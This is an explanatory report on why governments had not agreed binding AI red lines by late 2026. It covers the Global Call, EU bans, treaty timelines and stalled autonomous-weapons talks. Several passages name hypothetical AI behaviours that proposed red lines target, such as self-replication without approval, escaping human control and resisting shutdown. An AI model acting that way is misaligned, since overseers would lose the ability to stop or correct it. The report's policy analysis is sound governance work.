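# Why there is no binding international agreement on AI red lines by the end of 2026

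## What the call for AI red lines asked for and what governments have agreed

An AI red line is a prohibition on an AI behaviour, capability or use that applies regardless of the benefits of crossing it. On 22 September 2025, a campaign called the Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to agree on a set of red lines by the end of 2026. By early December 2026, they had not done so. The existing measures are a regional law that contains bans, a treaty that largely leaves each member to decide whether to ban anything, and a growing number of declarations and voluntary pledges.

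### Prohibitions, thresholds, standards and principles

Much of the language in international documents on AI resembles a red line but is a principle, a standard or a risk threshold. The differences are clear in the case of an AI model that could help someone make a biological weapon. A principle might be that AI should be safe and serve humanity, which almost any government can sign because it doesn't specify what is prohibited. A standard sets out how to do something that is allowed, such as how a developer should test a model's knowledge of dangerous viruses before release. A risk threshold is a level of danger that triggers a duty. For example, once tests show that the model gives a novice real help, the developer must add safeguards but may then go ahead. A red line bans the outcome itself, so nobody may deploy a system that gives such help, however useful the system is otherwise.

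In practice, the difference between a threshold and a red line can be small, since a developer whose safeguards work completely would satisfy both. The difference grows when the safeguards are only fairly good. Under a threshold, someone, often the developer, then judges whether they are sufficient.

Red lines also differ in whom they restrain. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, separates unacceptable uses from unacceptable behaviours. A ban on using AI for mass surveillance restrains the people who operate a system, though the system itself may be capable of surveillance. A ban on a behaviour, such as a system copying itself without human approval, requires developers to design the system so that it does not do this even when a user tells it to. The post calls for developers to prove compliance with bans on behaviours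 before deployment, much as the operator of a nuclear plant must, and concedes that makers of current language models probably could not.

### The text of the Global Call

Two non-profit groups, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, run the campaign, which they launched during the 80th session of the UN General Assembly. More than 200 people and 50 organisations had signed at the start. The campaign's site, *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, later listed over 300 people and 90 organisations, including 11 former heads of state and ministers and 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI; Ahmet Üzümcü, former head of the body that polices the ban on chemical weapons; and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI. Among the Chinese signatories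 are the computer scientist Andrew Yao, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the AI company Z.ai. The campaign invited individuals and organisations to sign, and no government is listed as a signatory.

The appeal's signatories set the end of 2026 as the deadline for governments to conclude an international "agreement" on such prohibitions. They want the lines to be clear, verifiable and "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms", and to build on existing frameworks and company commitments.

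Those paragraphs do not specify any prohibition. The organisers offer examples separately and say that the campaign endorses none in particular, because scientists and diplomats would have to work out the definitions. Some examples concern uses, such as handing nuclear launch authority to an AI system or deploying weapons that kill without meaningful human control. Others concern behaviours and capabilities, such as systems that replicate or significantly improve themselves without authorisation, or that people cannot immediately shut down once they lose control of them. Leaving the lines undefined made the appeal easy to sign, but it also left governments to choose and draft all of them in a little over fifteen months.

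### A treaty or a declaration

Whether the signatories meant a binding or a political "agreement" matters a great deal. A binding agreement creates obligations under international law for the states that join it, usually by ratifying a treaty, and the other parties can hold them to those obligations. A political agreement is a public commitment by governments that creates no legal obligation.

The demand for enforcement suggests a binding agreement. In their FAQ, the Global Call's organisers describe a treaty, national regulators that license advanced systems and punish violations, and an international technical body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Yet the OECD post, which invites readers to join the campaign, describes the goal for 2026 as an "international political agreement".

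The organisers' timetable fits the second reading better. They suggested that states endorse some initial red lines at the AI summit in India in February 2026, and that a UN meeting in Geneva in July produce an outcome document listing clear and verifiable ones. By the end of the year, either the General Assembly would welcome those lines in a resolution and invite negotiations, or a group of willing states would launch treaty negotiations through a joint ministerial statement. The plan therefore called for governments to endorse a list of prohibitions and decide to start drafting a treaty by December 2026, but not to finish the treaty by then.

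Governments have not concluded a treaty on AI red lines, which is not very surprising fifteen months after the call. They have also not reached a political agreement on the prohibitions or adopted a negotiating mandate, which is a formal decision by states to begin drafting in a given forum and with a given scope. The slowness of treaty-making cannot explain why they lack a political agreement and a mandate. Governments issued two declarations on frontier AI (the most capable models of the day) within seven weeks in the autumn of 2026, and neither contains a red line.

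### The binding rules and their reach

One treaty on AI exists, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature on 5 September 2024. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 states and is separate from the European Union. The United States, the United Kingdom, Israel and the European Union signed that day, and Canada and Japan followed in early 2025. China took no part in the drafting. Signing does not bind a state to the convention's terms. The convention enters into force only after five signatories ratify it, at least three of them Council of Europe members, and it then binds only those that have ratified it.

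The convention would not meet the Global Call's demands even if it had far more members. Its parties undertake to keep the use of AI compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must apply this to public authorities and to companies acting for them, but each party may choose how to deal with the rest of the private sector, which develops frontier AI. The convention does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. Article 16 requires each party to assess the need for a moratorium or ban on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, so a party that sees no need has complied. *AI governance through global red lines* overstates this provision by crediting the convention with a moratorium on AI that is incompatible with human rights.

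The European Union's AI Act comes much closer. Since February 2025 it has banned a short list of practices, including subliminal manipulation, exploiting people's vulnerabilities, social scoring, some kinds of biometric categorisation and certain uses of real-time remote biometric identification, such as live face recognition by police in public places. A company that breaks these bans risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The bans are enforceable red lines, and they also apply to foreign firms that sell into the EU.

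The EU AI Act's bans fall short of what the Global Call asked for in two ways. First, the Act is a regional law, so it does not govern what a company does in the United States or China for customers there, and it exempts military and national security uses everywhere. Second, the bans apply almost entirely to uses of AI. For behaviours that worry many of the Global Call's signatories, such as self-replication or escape from human control, the Act takes a threshold approach, requiring developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risks".

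### Pledges without legal force

The most widely adopted agreement resembling a red line predates the campaign. In 2021 all 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's educational, scientific and cultural organisation, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI that rejects the use of AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. The Global Call's organisers cite this as a precedent, and it shows that nearly every government will endorse some kind of prohibition. But the recommendation creates no legal duty and has no mechanism to deal with a state that ignores it. The organisers also cite a narrow political commitment, the 2024 understanding between the American and Chinese leaders that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons decisions.

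Company pledges cover more of the concerns about frontier AI. Around the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 20 technology organisations signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". In a parallel statement, 27 countries and the EU agreed to identify such thresholds too. The exception for adequately mitigated risks separates these commitments from red lines. Each company picks its own threshold, decides what counts as adequate mitigation, and can change both. Under OpenAI's framework, for example, if a model reaches a critical level of ability in cyberattacks, the company says it will halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet its own standard. This is a serious promise, but OpenAI sets the conditions for resuming development.

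On 21 September 2026, the leaders of Norway and Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which 20 states and the European Commission backed at launch. The signatories asked companies for mandatory testing before deployment, and asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. By 20 November, 32 states backed the call, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Neither the United States nor China was among the first signatories. Such an institution could one day police red lines, but the signatories have agreed only to explore creating it, and the call contains no prohibitions.

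French President Emmanuel Macron gathered a second group in Paris on 9 November. The Dutch government's copy of the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Two weeks later, Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publication of non-sensitive results, and better reporting of serious incidents. Developers also commit to mechanisms that can shut down models "within their control, including during training and internal use".

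That commitment is the closest either declaration comes to one of the Global Call's examples. The campaign's example would forbid building a system that people cannot stop once they have lost control of it, but the Paris signatories promise to install a switch only for operations they still control, which is the easier case. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the signatories had set no shared limits on risk and that CeSIA, one of the Global Call's two organisers, thought the text was weak. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta.

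### The UN dialogue in Geneva

The organisers of the Global Call had some hope for the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It was the first meeting on AI governance that was both held under a General Assembly mandate and open to every government. Secretary-General António Guterres later said 111 of the participating countries had never before taken part in any discussion on AI. Co-chair Rein Tammsaar, Estonia's ambassador, wanted the meeting to spark "AI's San Francisco moment", a reference to the 1945 conference that drew up the UN Charter.

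The purpose of the UN Global Dialogue was to exchange best practices, share national and regional experiences and build common approaches, according to *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), a press release from ITU, the UN agency for digital technologies. Delegates had no instruction to negotiate a text. In the consultations beforehand, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions, most groups ranked safety first, while only governments gave top priority to getting help with building their own AI capacity.

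The session kept to its mandate. UN News (2026) described it afterwards as a forum for open and inclusive discussion, and it did not produce the outcome document on red lines that the campaign had proposed. A second session is due in New York in May 2027, well after the Global Call's deadline.

### Guterres's appeal for a framework within a year

During the UN General Assembly's high-level week in September 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017. On 23 November, Guterres and the Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, hosted a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. At its close, Guterres asked member states to "begin discussions" on a multilateral AI risk management framework. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reported that the framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency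 requirements and independent oversight of advanced models, along with support for countries that cannot yet put these into practice. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that Guterres wanted states to develop the framework within a year.

A framework like this would be useful, but it would not be a treaty and, judging by the elements Guterres listed, would not set prohibitions. Three days before the summit, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, Amandeep Singh Gill, said, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation", and presented it as something countries could use to build national safety systems. The hosts planned no negotiated outcome for Bridgetown and kept military uses of AI off the agenda. The summit's closing document, the Bridgetown Call to Action, urges governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity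 in the global South.

Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that Secretary-General Guterres, speaking to the Security Council on 24 November, repeated an earlier call for urgent negotiations on a legally binding instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. For frontier AI, he asked instead for common baselines, common methods of evaluating and verifying risks, and work towards the framework. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so the one-year deadline will fall to his successor.

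## How to test explanations for a treaty that does not exist

Explanations for why governments have not agreed on AI red lines include the rivalry between the United States and China, American opposition to international rules, company lobbying, and the difficulty of checking compliance. Most of these obstacles are real, but it is hard to tell which ones made a difference because several may each have been enough to prevent an agreement.

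### Necessary causes, sufficient causes and overdetermination

An obstacle is a sufficient cause of the missing agreement if it would have prevented one whatever else was true. It is a necessary cause if governments would have agreed without it. When two or more sufficient causes are present, the outcome is overdetermined, and none of them is necessary. If one obstacle were removed and governments still did not agree, that would not show that the obstacle was too weak to prevent an agreement by itself.

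Some obstacles block an agreement only in combination. For example, rival states might accept a ban if they could verify each other's compliance, and friendly states might accept one without verification. Rivalry and poor verification would then each be necessary to block a ban, but neither would be sufficient.

A treaty that nobody drafted also leaves little evidence. Historians have to rely mostly on speeches in which governments explain their reluctance, whereas for a signed treaty they can see what each side conceded and when. A government with several reasons for its reluctance will tend to give the one that sounds best.

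### Research on nonregimes

Political scientists call the agreed rules on an international issue a regime. *International Nonregimes* (Dimitrov, Sprinz and colleagues, 2007) proposed studying nonregimes, which it defines as public policy arenas without multilateral agreements for coordinating policy. An issue counts as an arena only if at least three countries already have established policy on it. Prohibitions on AI qualify because the EU's bans apply in 27 countries.

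Some scholars have complained that theories of treaty-making were built almost entirely from treaties that exist, and so had no control group. For example, researchers credit networks of scientific experts with helping to bring about environmental treaties. But similar networks have worked just as hard on coral reefs, for which there is no treaty, so finding such a network behind every successful treaty would not show that it made the difference.

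The opposite mistake is to dismiss a factor because it was present in a failure. If a treaty requires scientific consensus, every successful negotiation will have had it, but so will some that failed for other reasons. Dimitrov and colleagues therefore want researchers to compare failures with successes, and to leave out failures where success was never possible. They consider a missing treaty worth explaining if states could all have gained from one and at least one other condition favoured it, such as public pressure or the backing of the leading power. A political agreement on AI red lines or a negotiating mandate plausibly meets that standard, even if a finished treaty by the end of 2026 does not.

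The same paper divides treaty-making into three stages: no serious effort, systematic effort, and success. Issues can stay at the first stage (Type A), get stuck at the second (Type B), or fall back from the second to the first when governments abandon talks (Type C). Preparatory negotiations count as serious effort, but suggesting that a treaty would be desirable does not. By that standard, AI red lines were still at the first stage in December 2026, apart from autonomous weapons, on which states have held separate UN talks for years.

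The paper's example of an issue stuck at the first stage is coral reefs, where the usual obstacles to a treaty were absent. No industry lobbied against protection, and tourism and pharmaceutical companies stood to gain from it. The United States, Japan, France and Australia provided leadership and money. Governments nevertheless preferred an informal network. The paper attributes this partly to weak evidence that the loss of one country's reefs harms others, which left states with little reason to take on obligations to each other. An issue can apparently go without a treaty even when there is hardly any opposition to one.

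### The forest convention that failed before Rio

The failed attempt to agree on a global forest convention is better documented and faced more obstacles. *The Development of Global Forest Policy* (Chaytor 2001) traces the idea to a G7 meeting in July 1990. Governments hoped to have a convention ready to sign at the UN Conference on Environment and Development in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992. Industrial countries stressed that forests everywhere help to stabilise the climate and preserve species. Malaysia defended its sovereign right to exploit its own forests. India suspected that rich countries wanted to use tropical forests to absorb carbon instead of cutting their own emissions. Many developing countries added that debt and low commodity prices left them unable to conserve forests, and that a convention was unlikely to succeed unless it dealt with these problems.

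Governments gave up on a forest convention some nine months or more before the 1992 Rio summit, though sources differ on when. According to India Environment Portal's *Forests of global contention*, delegates settled for a statement of principles without legal force at the second preparatory meeting, in March 1991. Chaytor places the end of the attempt at the third meeting, which ran from August to early September. The Forest Principles that governments adopted at Rio affirm each state's sovereign right to use its forests.

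The United States was the first state to propose the forest convention, and it led the negotiations. Davenport (2005), in *An Alternative Explanation for the Failure of the UNCED Forest Negotiations*, uses interviews, documents and counterfactual scenarios to argue that the United States could have won over the opponents, but that the treaty's domestic benefits did not justify what this would have cost. Other discussions of the case often blame Malaysia and other developing countries for putting sovereignty above everything else.

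*North-South Conflicts and Power Distribution in UNCED Negotiations* (de Campos Mello, 1993) explains the outcome through bargaining power. Industrial countries wanted a change and faced public pressure at home to get it, while developing countries had little to gain in the short term from logging less unless someone paid them. This gave developing countries, usually the weaker side, more bargaining power on this issue. That explanation fits well with Davenport's because developing countries could ask a high price, which the United States would not pay. Both are hard to reconcile with the sovereignty explanation, which implies that no price would have been enough.

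Dimitrov and colleagues list other obstacles too, including the number of states involved, logging and farming interests, and the heavier burden a treaty would place on countries with large forests. They treat a gap in the science as fundamental. Researchers had good figures for the rate of deforestation but little reliable evidence that it harmed other countries, so Brazil and others could argue that forests were a national matter.

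Governments at Rio also produced binding conventions on climate change and biodiversity, despite a similar split between rich and poor countries and a similar number of negotiating states. Much of the world's biodiversity lies inside national borders, as forests do. So neither sovereignty nor the number of states is always enough to prevent a treaty, though either may have been a bigger obstacle for forests.

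Then two of the main countries changed sides. *A farce on forests* (1997), an article in the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth, reported that Malaysia now supported a convention, alongside Canada, Finland, Germany and the Netherlands. The United States had come out against it in 1995 and was now its chief opponent, apparently because the American timber industry feared sanctions. Some environmental groups had also turned against it, and Greenpeace called it "political tokenism". Anyone who predicted in 1992 that Malaysia's support would produce a treaty would have been wrong. It is hard to tell whether earlier American support had carried little risk while other countries were certain to refuse, or whether the timber industry's worries were new.

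Governments have kept talking about forests ever since. Two UN bodies held eight rounds of talks between 1995 and 2000, and states then created the UN Forum on Forests, which Dimitrov (2005), in *Hostage to Norms*, calls "a hollow entity deliberately deprived of decision-making powers". According to Dimitrov and colleagues, both camps wanted a weak forum, because opponents of a treaty wanted to protect national control and supporters such as Canada and France wanted to show that only a treaty would work. The forum adopted a non-binding instrument in 2007. It met again in May 2026, and Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 11–15 May 2026* (2026) describes preparations for a review of the whole arrangement in 2030. Arts (2021), in *Forest Governance*, notes that many declarations, programmes and labelling schemes have appeared in the meantime, most of them voluntary. More than three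 decades of forest talks have not produced a binding convention, so the growing number of AI declarations is weak evidence that a treaty is coming.

### Four tests for the explanations

Dimitrov and colleagues recommend comparing failures both with successes that closely resemble them and with cases that differ in most respects. They also recommend using counterfactuals, or asking what would have happened if something had been different, while changing as few known facts as possible. Their advice leads to four tests for explanations of the missing agreement on AI red lines.

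**Timing.** A factor can help explain the absence of a treaty only if it was at work when and where talks stopped or could have started but did not. The forest convention was out of reach by September 1991, so nothing that happened at the later Rio summit can explain its failure. Governments never started drafting an agreement on AI red lines, so the moments to examine are those at which they could have taken up the campaign's proposal and did not, such as the summit in India in February 2026 and the UN Global Dialogue in July. Passing this test is weak evidence for a factor, because many other things were also true at those moments.

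One way to test an explanation is to check whether governments have made other treaties despite the factor it blames. For instance, they banned biological weapons in 1972 without a system of inspections, so poor verification does not always prevent a treaty. One such case refutes the claim that a factor always blocks agreement, but the factor could still block agreement on AI, where it may be stronger or may combine with others. The comparison is stronger evidence when the two cases closely resemble each other.

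One test of an explanation is whether agreement went further on the red lines where the proposed obstacle is weaker. Small arms show how this test works. At a UN conference in 2001, governments adopted a non-binding programme of action against the illicit trade in small arms but left out the legal trade, which some states valued for their arms industries and others as a tool of foreign policy. The programme's limits closely match those interests. This is good evidence that the interests mattered, because the states, the forum and the date were the same for both kinds of trade. For AI, if verification were the main obstacle, we would expect governments to have gone further on prohibitions that outsiders can check than on those that can be checked only with access to a company's computers.

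The **removal** test is to consider who would still refuse if the factor vanished. This is the most direct check for overdetermination, but also the most speculative of the four tests, because it depends on judging what governments would have done. The rule about changing few facts limits the speculation. It allows us to suppose that an American administration favoured binding rules, but not that China and the leading AI companies had changed their minds too. The answer should also allow for governments that have not yet had to say no, as the American reversal on forests shows. If others would still refuse, the factor was not necessary to the failure, though it may still have been sufficient.

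### An illustration with five conditions

The effect of several obstacles at once is easier to see with numbers. The ones here are invented for illustration and are not estimates for AI. Suppose that an agreement needs five things: American consent, Chinese consent, a workable definition, a means of verification and a group of states willing to lead. Each has a chance of one half, and they are independent, meaning that success on one does not change the odds of the others. The chance that all five hold is

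½ × ½ × ½ × ½ × ½ = 1/32, or about 3%.

If diplomats then secure one condition for certain, four uncertain ones remain and the chance rises to 1/16, or about 6%. That is real progress, but there would most likely still be no agreement. Later successes raise the chance by more. Securing the fourth condition raises it from 25% to 50%, and securing the fifth makes agreement certain. Removing the same obstacle can therefore seem trivial or decisive, depending on how many others remain.

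This arithmetic is a poor way to make forecasts. An analyst who split the five conditions into ten and gave each a chance of one half would get 0.1% without learning anything new. The assumption of independence is also unrealistic, because a single event can make several conditions more or less likely at once.

Suppose there is a one-in-five chance of a serious AI disaster, which would change public opinion and make rival governments more willing to cooperate. Each condition has a 90% chance of holding if the disaster happens and a 40% chance if it does not. The overall chance for each condition is still one half (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5), but the chance that all five hold is now about 13%, roughly four times as high as before. Nearly all of that comes from the disaster scenario, where the chance of agreement is 59%, compared with 1% without a disaster. Securing one condition in advance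 raises the total only from 13% to 15%.

Meeting one condition can also make another less likely. A disaster might persuade the public that AI needs limits but deepen the rivalry between governments, if each blamed the other or decided it was too dangerous to fall behind. Something similar may have happened with forests, where the compensation that might have won over developing countries would have made the treaty less attractive to the United States. When conditions conflict like this, the chance of agreement can fall below 3% even though each condition alone still has a chance of one half.

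## How treaties are made and how long they take

The simplest explanation for the lack of an agreement is that governments had too little time. The Global Call set a deadline a little over fifteen months away, and most treaties take years. Whether this explanation works depends on which steps of the process take the most time and who can delay each one.

### From proposal to entry into force

A treaty begins with a proposal, which may come from a government, an international organisation or a campaign. Nobody can stop others from proposing a treaty, but governments can ignore the proposal.

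The next step is a negotiating mandate, and the forum determines who can block it. Under a consensus rule, any participating state can block it. The UN General Assembly decides by vote, so a majority there can open negotiations even if the great powers object. In December 2016, 113 states voted to start talks on banning nuclear weapons, and 35, including the United States and Russia, voted against. Willing states can also bypass the UN and give themselves a mandate. In Oslo in February 2007, 46 governments declared that they would conclude a treaty on cluster munitions by the end of 2008.

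Delegates then draft the text, usually working from a chair's version and putting square brackets around disputed words. Once they settle the wording, they adopt it. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets the default rules, an international conference adopts a text by a two-thirds vote unless it chooses a different rule. Adoption does not bind any state. Signing commits a state not to defeat the treaty's purpose, but the state takes on the treaty's obligations only by ratifying, which in many countries requires parliamentary approval (in the United States, two-thirds of the Senate). Any state can stay out at this stage, but it usually cannot stop the others from joining.

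A treaty enters into force once enough states have ratified it. The drafters choose the threshold, and they can give particular states a veto by requiring their ratification. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which the General Assembly adopted in 1996, requires ratification by all 44 listed states. Some have refused, so the treaty is still not in force thirty years later.

### The missing mandate

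AI red lines never got past the proposal stage. Four weeks before the Global Call, the General Assembly adopted Resolution 79/325 by consensus. It created a panel of forty scientific experts and the UN Global Dialogue (Mishra and Manger, 2025, *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part*), but it did not require anyone to draft prohibitions. A separate resolution on military AI provided for a meeting in 2026 to exchange views and consider next steps. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Arms Control Association) reports that five states voted against the resolution, including the United States, which had supported a similar one a year earlier. The Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI on 23 September 2026, but *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) describes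 it as a briefing.

Governments had a text to start from. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), published by researchers, contains a complete example of a treaty that would postpone the development of AI far more capable than humans, potentially for decades. But without a mandate to negotiate, a draft like this is only a proposal.

Autonomous weapons came closest to a mandate to negotiate a binding agreement. Governments have discussed them since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Its 128 parties decide by consensus. At their review conference in Geneva in November 2026, a clear majority first backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Halfway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots published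 its count in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed over the last two days of negotiations. By Thursday evening, "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday the proposal became a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand. At about two on Saturday morning, the text still proposed to negotiate an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions, but no longer specified whether it would be binding. Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions, and by 3.30 both had been removed. The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", so any of them can also block a binding rule later.

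Løvold clearly favours a treaty, and some of the detail is second-hand because the decisive sessions were held behind closed doors, but the outcome is not in doubt. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) also reports that diplomats could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate, and *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (JURIST, 2026) also attributes this to American and Russian opposition. Under the Vienna Convention's default rule, 86 votes would have been enough if all 128 parties had voted. States that support a binding instrument in principle might not vote for a particular text, but the consensus rule is probably why the talks produced no mandate rather than a weak one.

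### Ten treaties compared

How long a treaty took depends heavily on the starting date. The table below gives the time from the first prominent proposal and from the mandate, in both cases until states adopted the text. For the first three treaties, adoption means the General Assembly's endorsement of a text that a smaller disarmament body in Geneva had negotiated.

| Treaty | First proposal | Mandate | Text adopted | Years from proposal | Years from mandate |
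|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Oct 1958 (Ireland) | Nov 1965 | June 1968 | 9.7 | 2.6 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Aug 1968 (United Kingdom) | Dec 1969 | Dec 1971 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Sept 1969 (Soviet Union and allies) | Feb 1984 | Nov 1992 | 23.2 | 8.8 |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | Apr 1983 (Nordic states) | Mar 1985 | Sept 1987 | 4.4 | 2.5 |
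| UN climate convention | June 1988 (Toronto conference) | Dec 1990 | May 1992 | 3.9 | 1.4 |
| Mine Ban Treaty | Oct 1992 (campaign groups) | Oct 1996 | Sept 1997 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions | Nov 2003 (campaign groups) | Feb 2007 | May 2008 | 4.5 | 1.3 |
| Nuclear ban treaty | Apr 2007 (campaign groups) | Dec 2016 | July 2017 | 10.2 | 0.5 |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Sept 2019 (Council of Europe) | Jan 2022 | May 2024 | 4.7 | 2.4 |
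| WHO Pandemic Agreement | Nov 2020 (President of the European Council) | Dec 2021 | May 2025 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| AI red lines | Sept 2025 (Global Call) | None | None | – | – |

Dating a treaty's first proposal takes some judgement. The nuclear ban treaty would have taken nearly twenty years if counted from the model convention that Costa Rica circulated at the UN in 1997, and the campaign against cluster munitions revived ideas from the 1970s. Mandates are easier to date, although the Mine Ban Treaty's mandate was an invitation from Canada's foreign minister to return in just over a year to sign a treaty.

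None of the ten treaties went from first proposal to adopted text within fifteen months (about 1.3 years), and the median was 4.6 years. Counted from the mandate, the median was 2.2 years. The bans on nuclear weapons, landmines and cluster munitions each took about fifteen months or less from that point, and the climate convention took just over a month longer. The treaties then needed more time to enter into force. Among the older treaties, the Montreal Protocol was the quickest to do so, fifteen months after adoption, while the Chemical Weapons Convention took more than four years.

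The list of precedents on the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* site makes such comparisons harder. It gives the year of entry into force for the treaties on nuclear non-proliferation, biological weapons and chemical weapons, but the year of adoption for the Montreal Protocol and the bans on landmines and nuclear weapons. It also includes the UN Declaration on Human Cloning, which is not binding. The precedents support the claim that rival governments can agree on prohibitions, but they provide little evidence about whether governments can do so in fifteen months.

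### What lengthens negotiations

Ten chosen examples cannot show which features of a negotiation slow it down, but researchers have studied this with larger samples. *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements* (Simonelli, 2011) uses data on 168 agreements to test whether the length of talks depended on the number of parties, the intended duration of the agreement, and the involvement of international and non-governmental organisations. Simonelli found that it matters whether a non-state actor makes the first proposal. *International Multilateral Agreement Negotiations* (Gilligan and Simonelli) introduces a related dataset that records the length of talks, the first proposer and the number of negotiating states for 170 agreements. Who makes the first proposal could matter for AI red lines, since two non-profits launched the campaign.

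The number of states has a clearer effect, at least in trade. Rose and Moser, in *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, studied 88 regional trade agreements from 1988 to 2009 and found that talks took longer with more countries at the table. They used a Cox proportional hazards model, a method that medical researchers also use to study survival times. Applied to negotiations, it estimates the rate at which talks still under way at time t come to a conclusion:

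h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(βx)

Here h₀(t) is the baseline rate, x is a feature such as the number of countries, and β measures the feature's effect. If adding a group of countries made e^(βx) equal to one half, for example, talks of any given age would be half as likely to finish in the next month. The method is useful because researchers don't need to assume how the baseline rate changes as talks continue.

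Trade deals are a loose guide to prohibitions on AI, and having few parties does not guarantee a quick agreement. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* notes that the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated intermittently for nine years before reaching the 1991 START treaty on nuclear arms.

Agreements also take longer to negotiate when they have no end date. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff, 2015) examined a random sample of agreements on different subjects and found that bargaining lasted twice as long for those without an end date as for those that had one or were otherwise short-term. This is likely because states bargain harder over terms they will have to live with indefinitely. Red lines would probably have no end date, which could slow their negotiation. Governments might agree sooner on prohibitions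 that lapse after five years unless renewed, but an expiry date would also encourage companies and rival states to prepare for the ban to end.

Decision rules also affect how long negotiations take. When every state must consent, each has an incentive to commit early to a demanding position, because the others cannot reach an agreement without it. Under majority voting, a state that does this risks being left out of the deal. Large memberships and long gaps between meetings make consensus even harder to reach, and the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) has both.

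These findings all come from agreements that states eventually concluded, and they mostly leave out the time before talks began. AI red lines were still at that stage at the end of 2026.

### Was there too little time?

Fifteen months was almost certainly too short to finish a treaty. The treaties that governments drafted that quickly had a mandate, a core of willing states and years of preparation. Campaigners and sympathetic governments had already built support for the landmine and cluster munitions bans outside the consensus forum. Supporters of the nuclear ban had held three international conferences on the effects of nuclear weapons, and a UN working group had recommended negotiations. Most of these treaties were also faster because governments went ahead without the great powers. That isn't strictly necessary, since the United States joined the climate convention, which was also drafted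 quickly.

A mandate was a more realistic goal, but still an ambitious one. Of the ten treaties, only the Pandemic Agreement went from first proposal to mandate in under fifteen months, taking nearly thirteen during the worst pandemic in a century. The Biological Weapons Convention took sixteen months, and the others took between about two and fourteen years. But a group of Chinese and Western scientists had called for several AI red lines in Beijing in March 2024, before the Global Call. Counting from then, governments had well over two and a half years, which was enough time for the ozone and climate mandates as well as the two faster ones.

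Lack of time does much less to explain why there is no political agreement, since governments found time for two declarations on frontier AI in the autumn of 2026.

A later deadline would probably not have been enough either. By November 2026, governments had discussed autonomous weapons for twelve years and still could not agree to negotiate. A deadline at the end of 2028 would have given the Global Call's supporters time to prepare a text and recruit governments, but any state that opposed binding rules could have kept blocking them in consensus forums. The shortage of time was enough to prevent a treaty by December 2026, but it does not explain why governments did not start on one.

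### The cost of waiting

The campaign's organisers argue that allowing ten years for an agreement would leave governments less room to act, both technically and politically. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) develops this argument in detail. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley that favours an international halt to the development of the most powerful systems.

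Barnett assumes governments would restrain AI by limiting the compute (processing power) developers may use to train a model. Governments would gather AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips, and restrict research that helps people train dangerous models with less compute. Barnett lists fifteen developments that would make this harder and judges whether governments could undo them: four are reversible, six are difficult to reverse, and five are almost impossible to reverse.

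Three of the four reversible developments are political: company influence, states' refusal of international verification, and a lack of deterrence. The nearly irreversible ones are all technical, including progress in training methods and the creation or release of a catastrophically dangerous model. If this is right, governments that wait for political conditions to improve may be able to agree only after an effective agreement is no longer possible.

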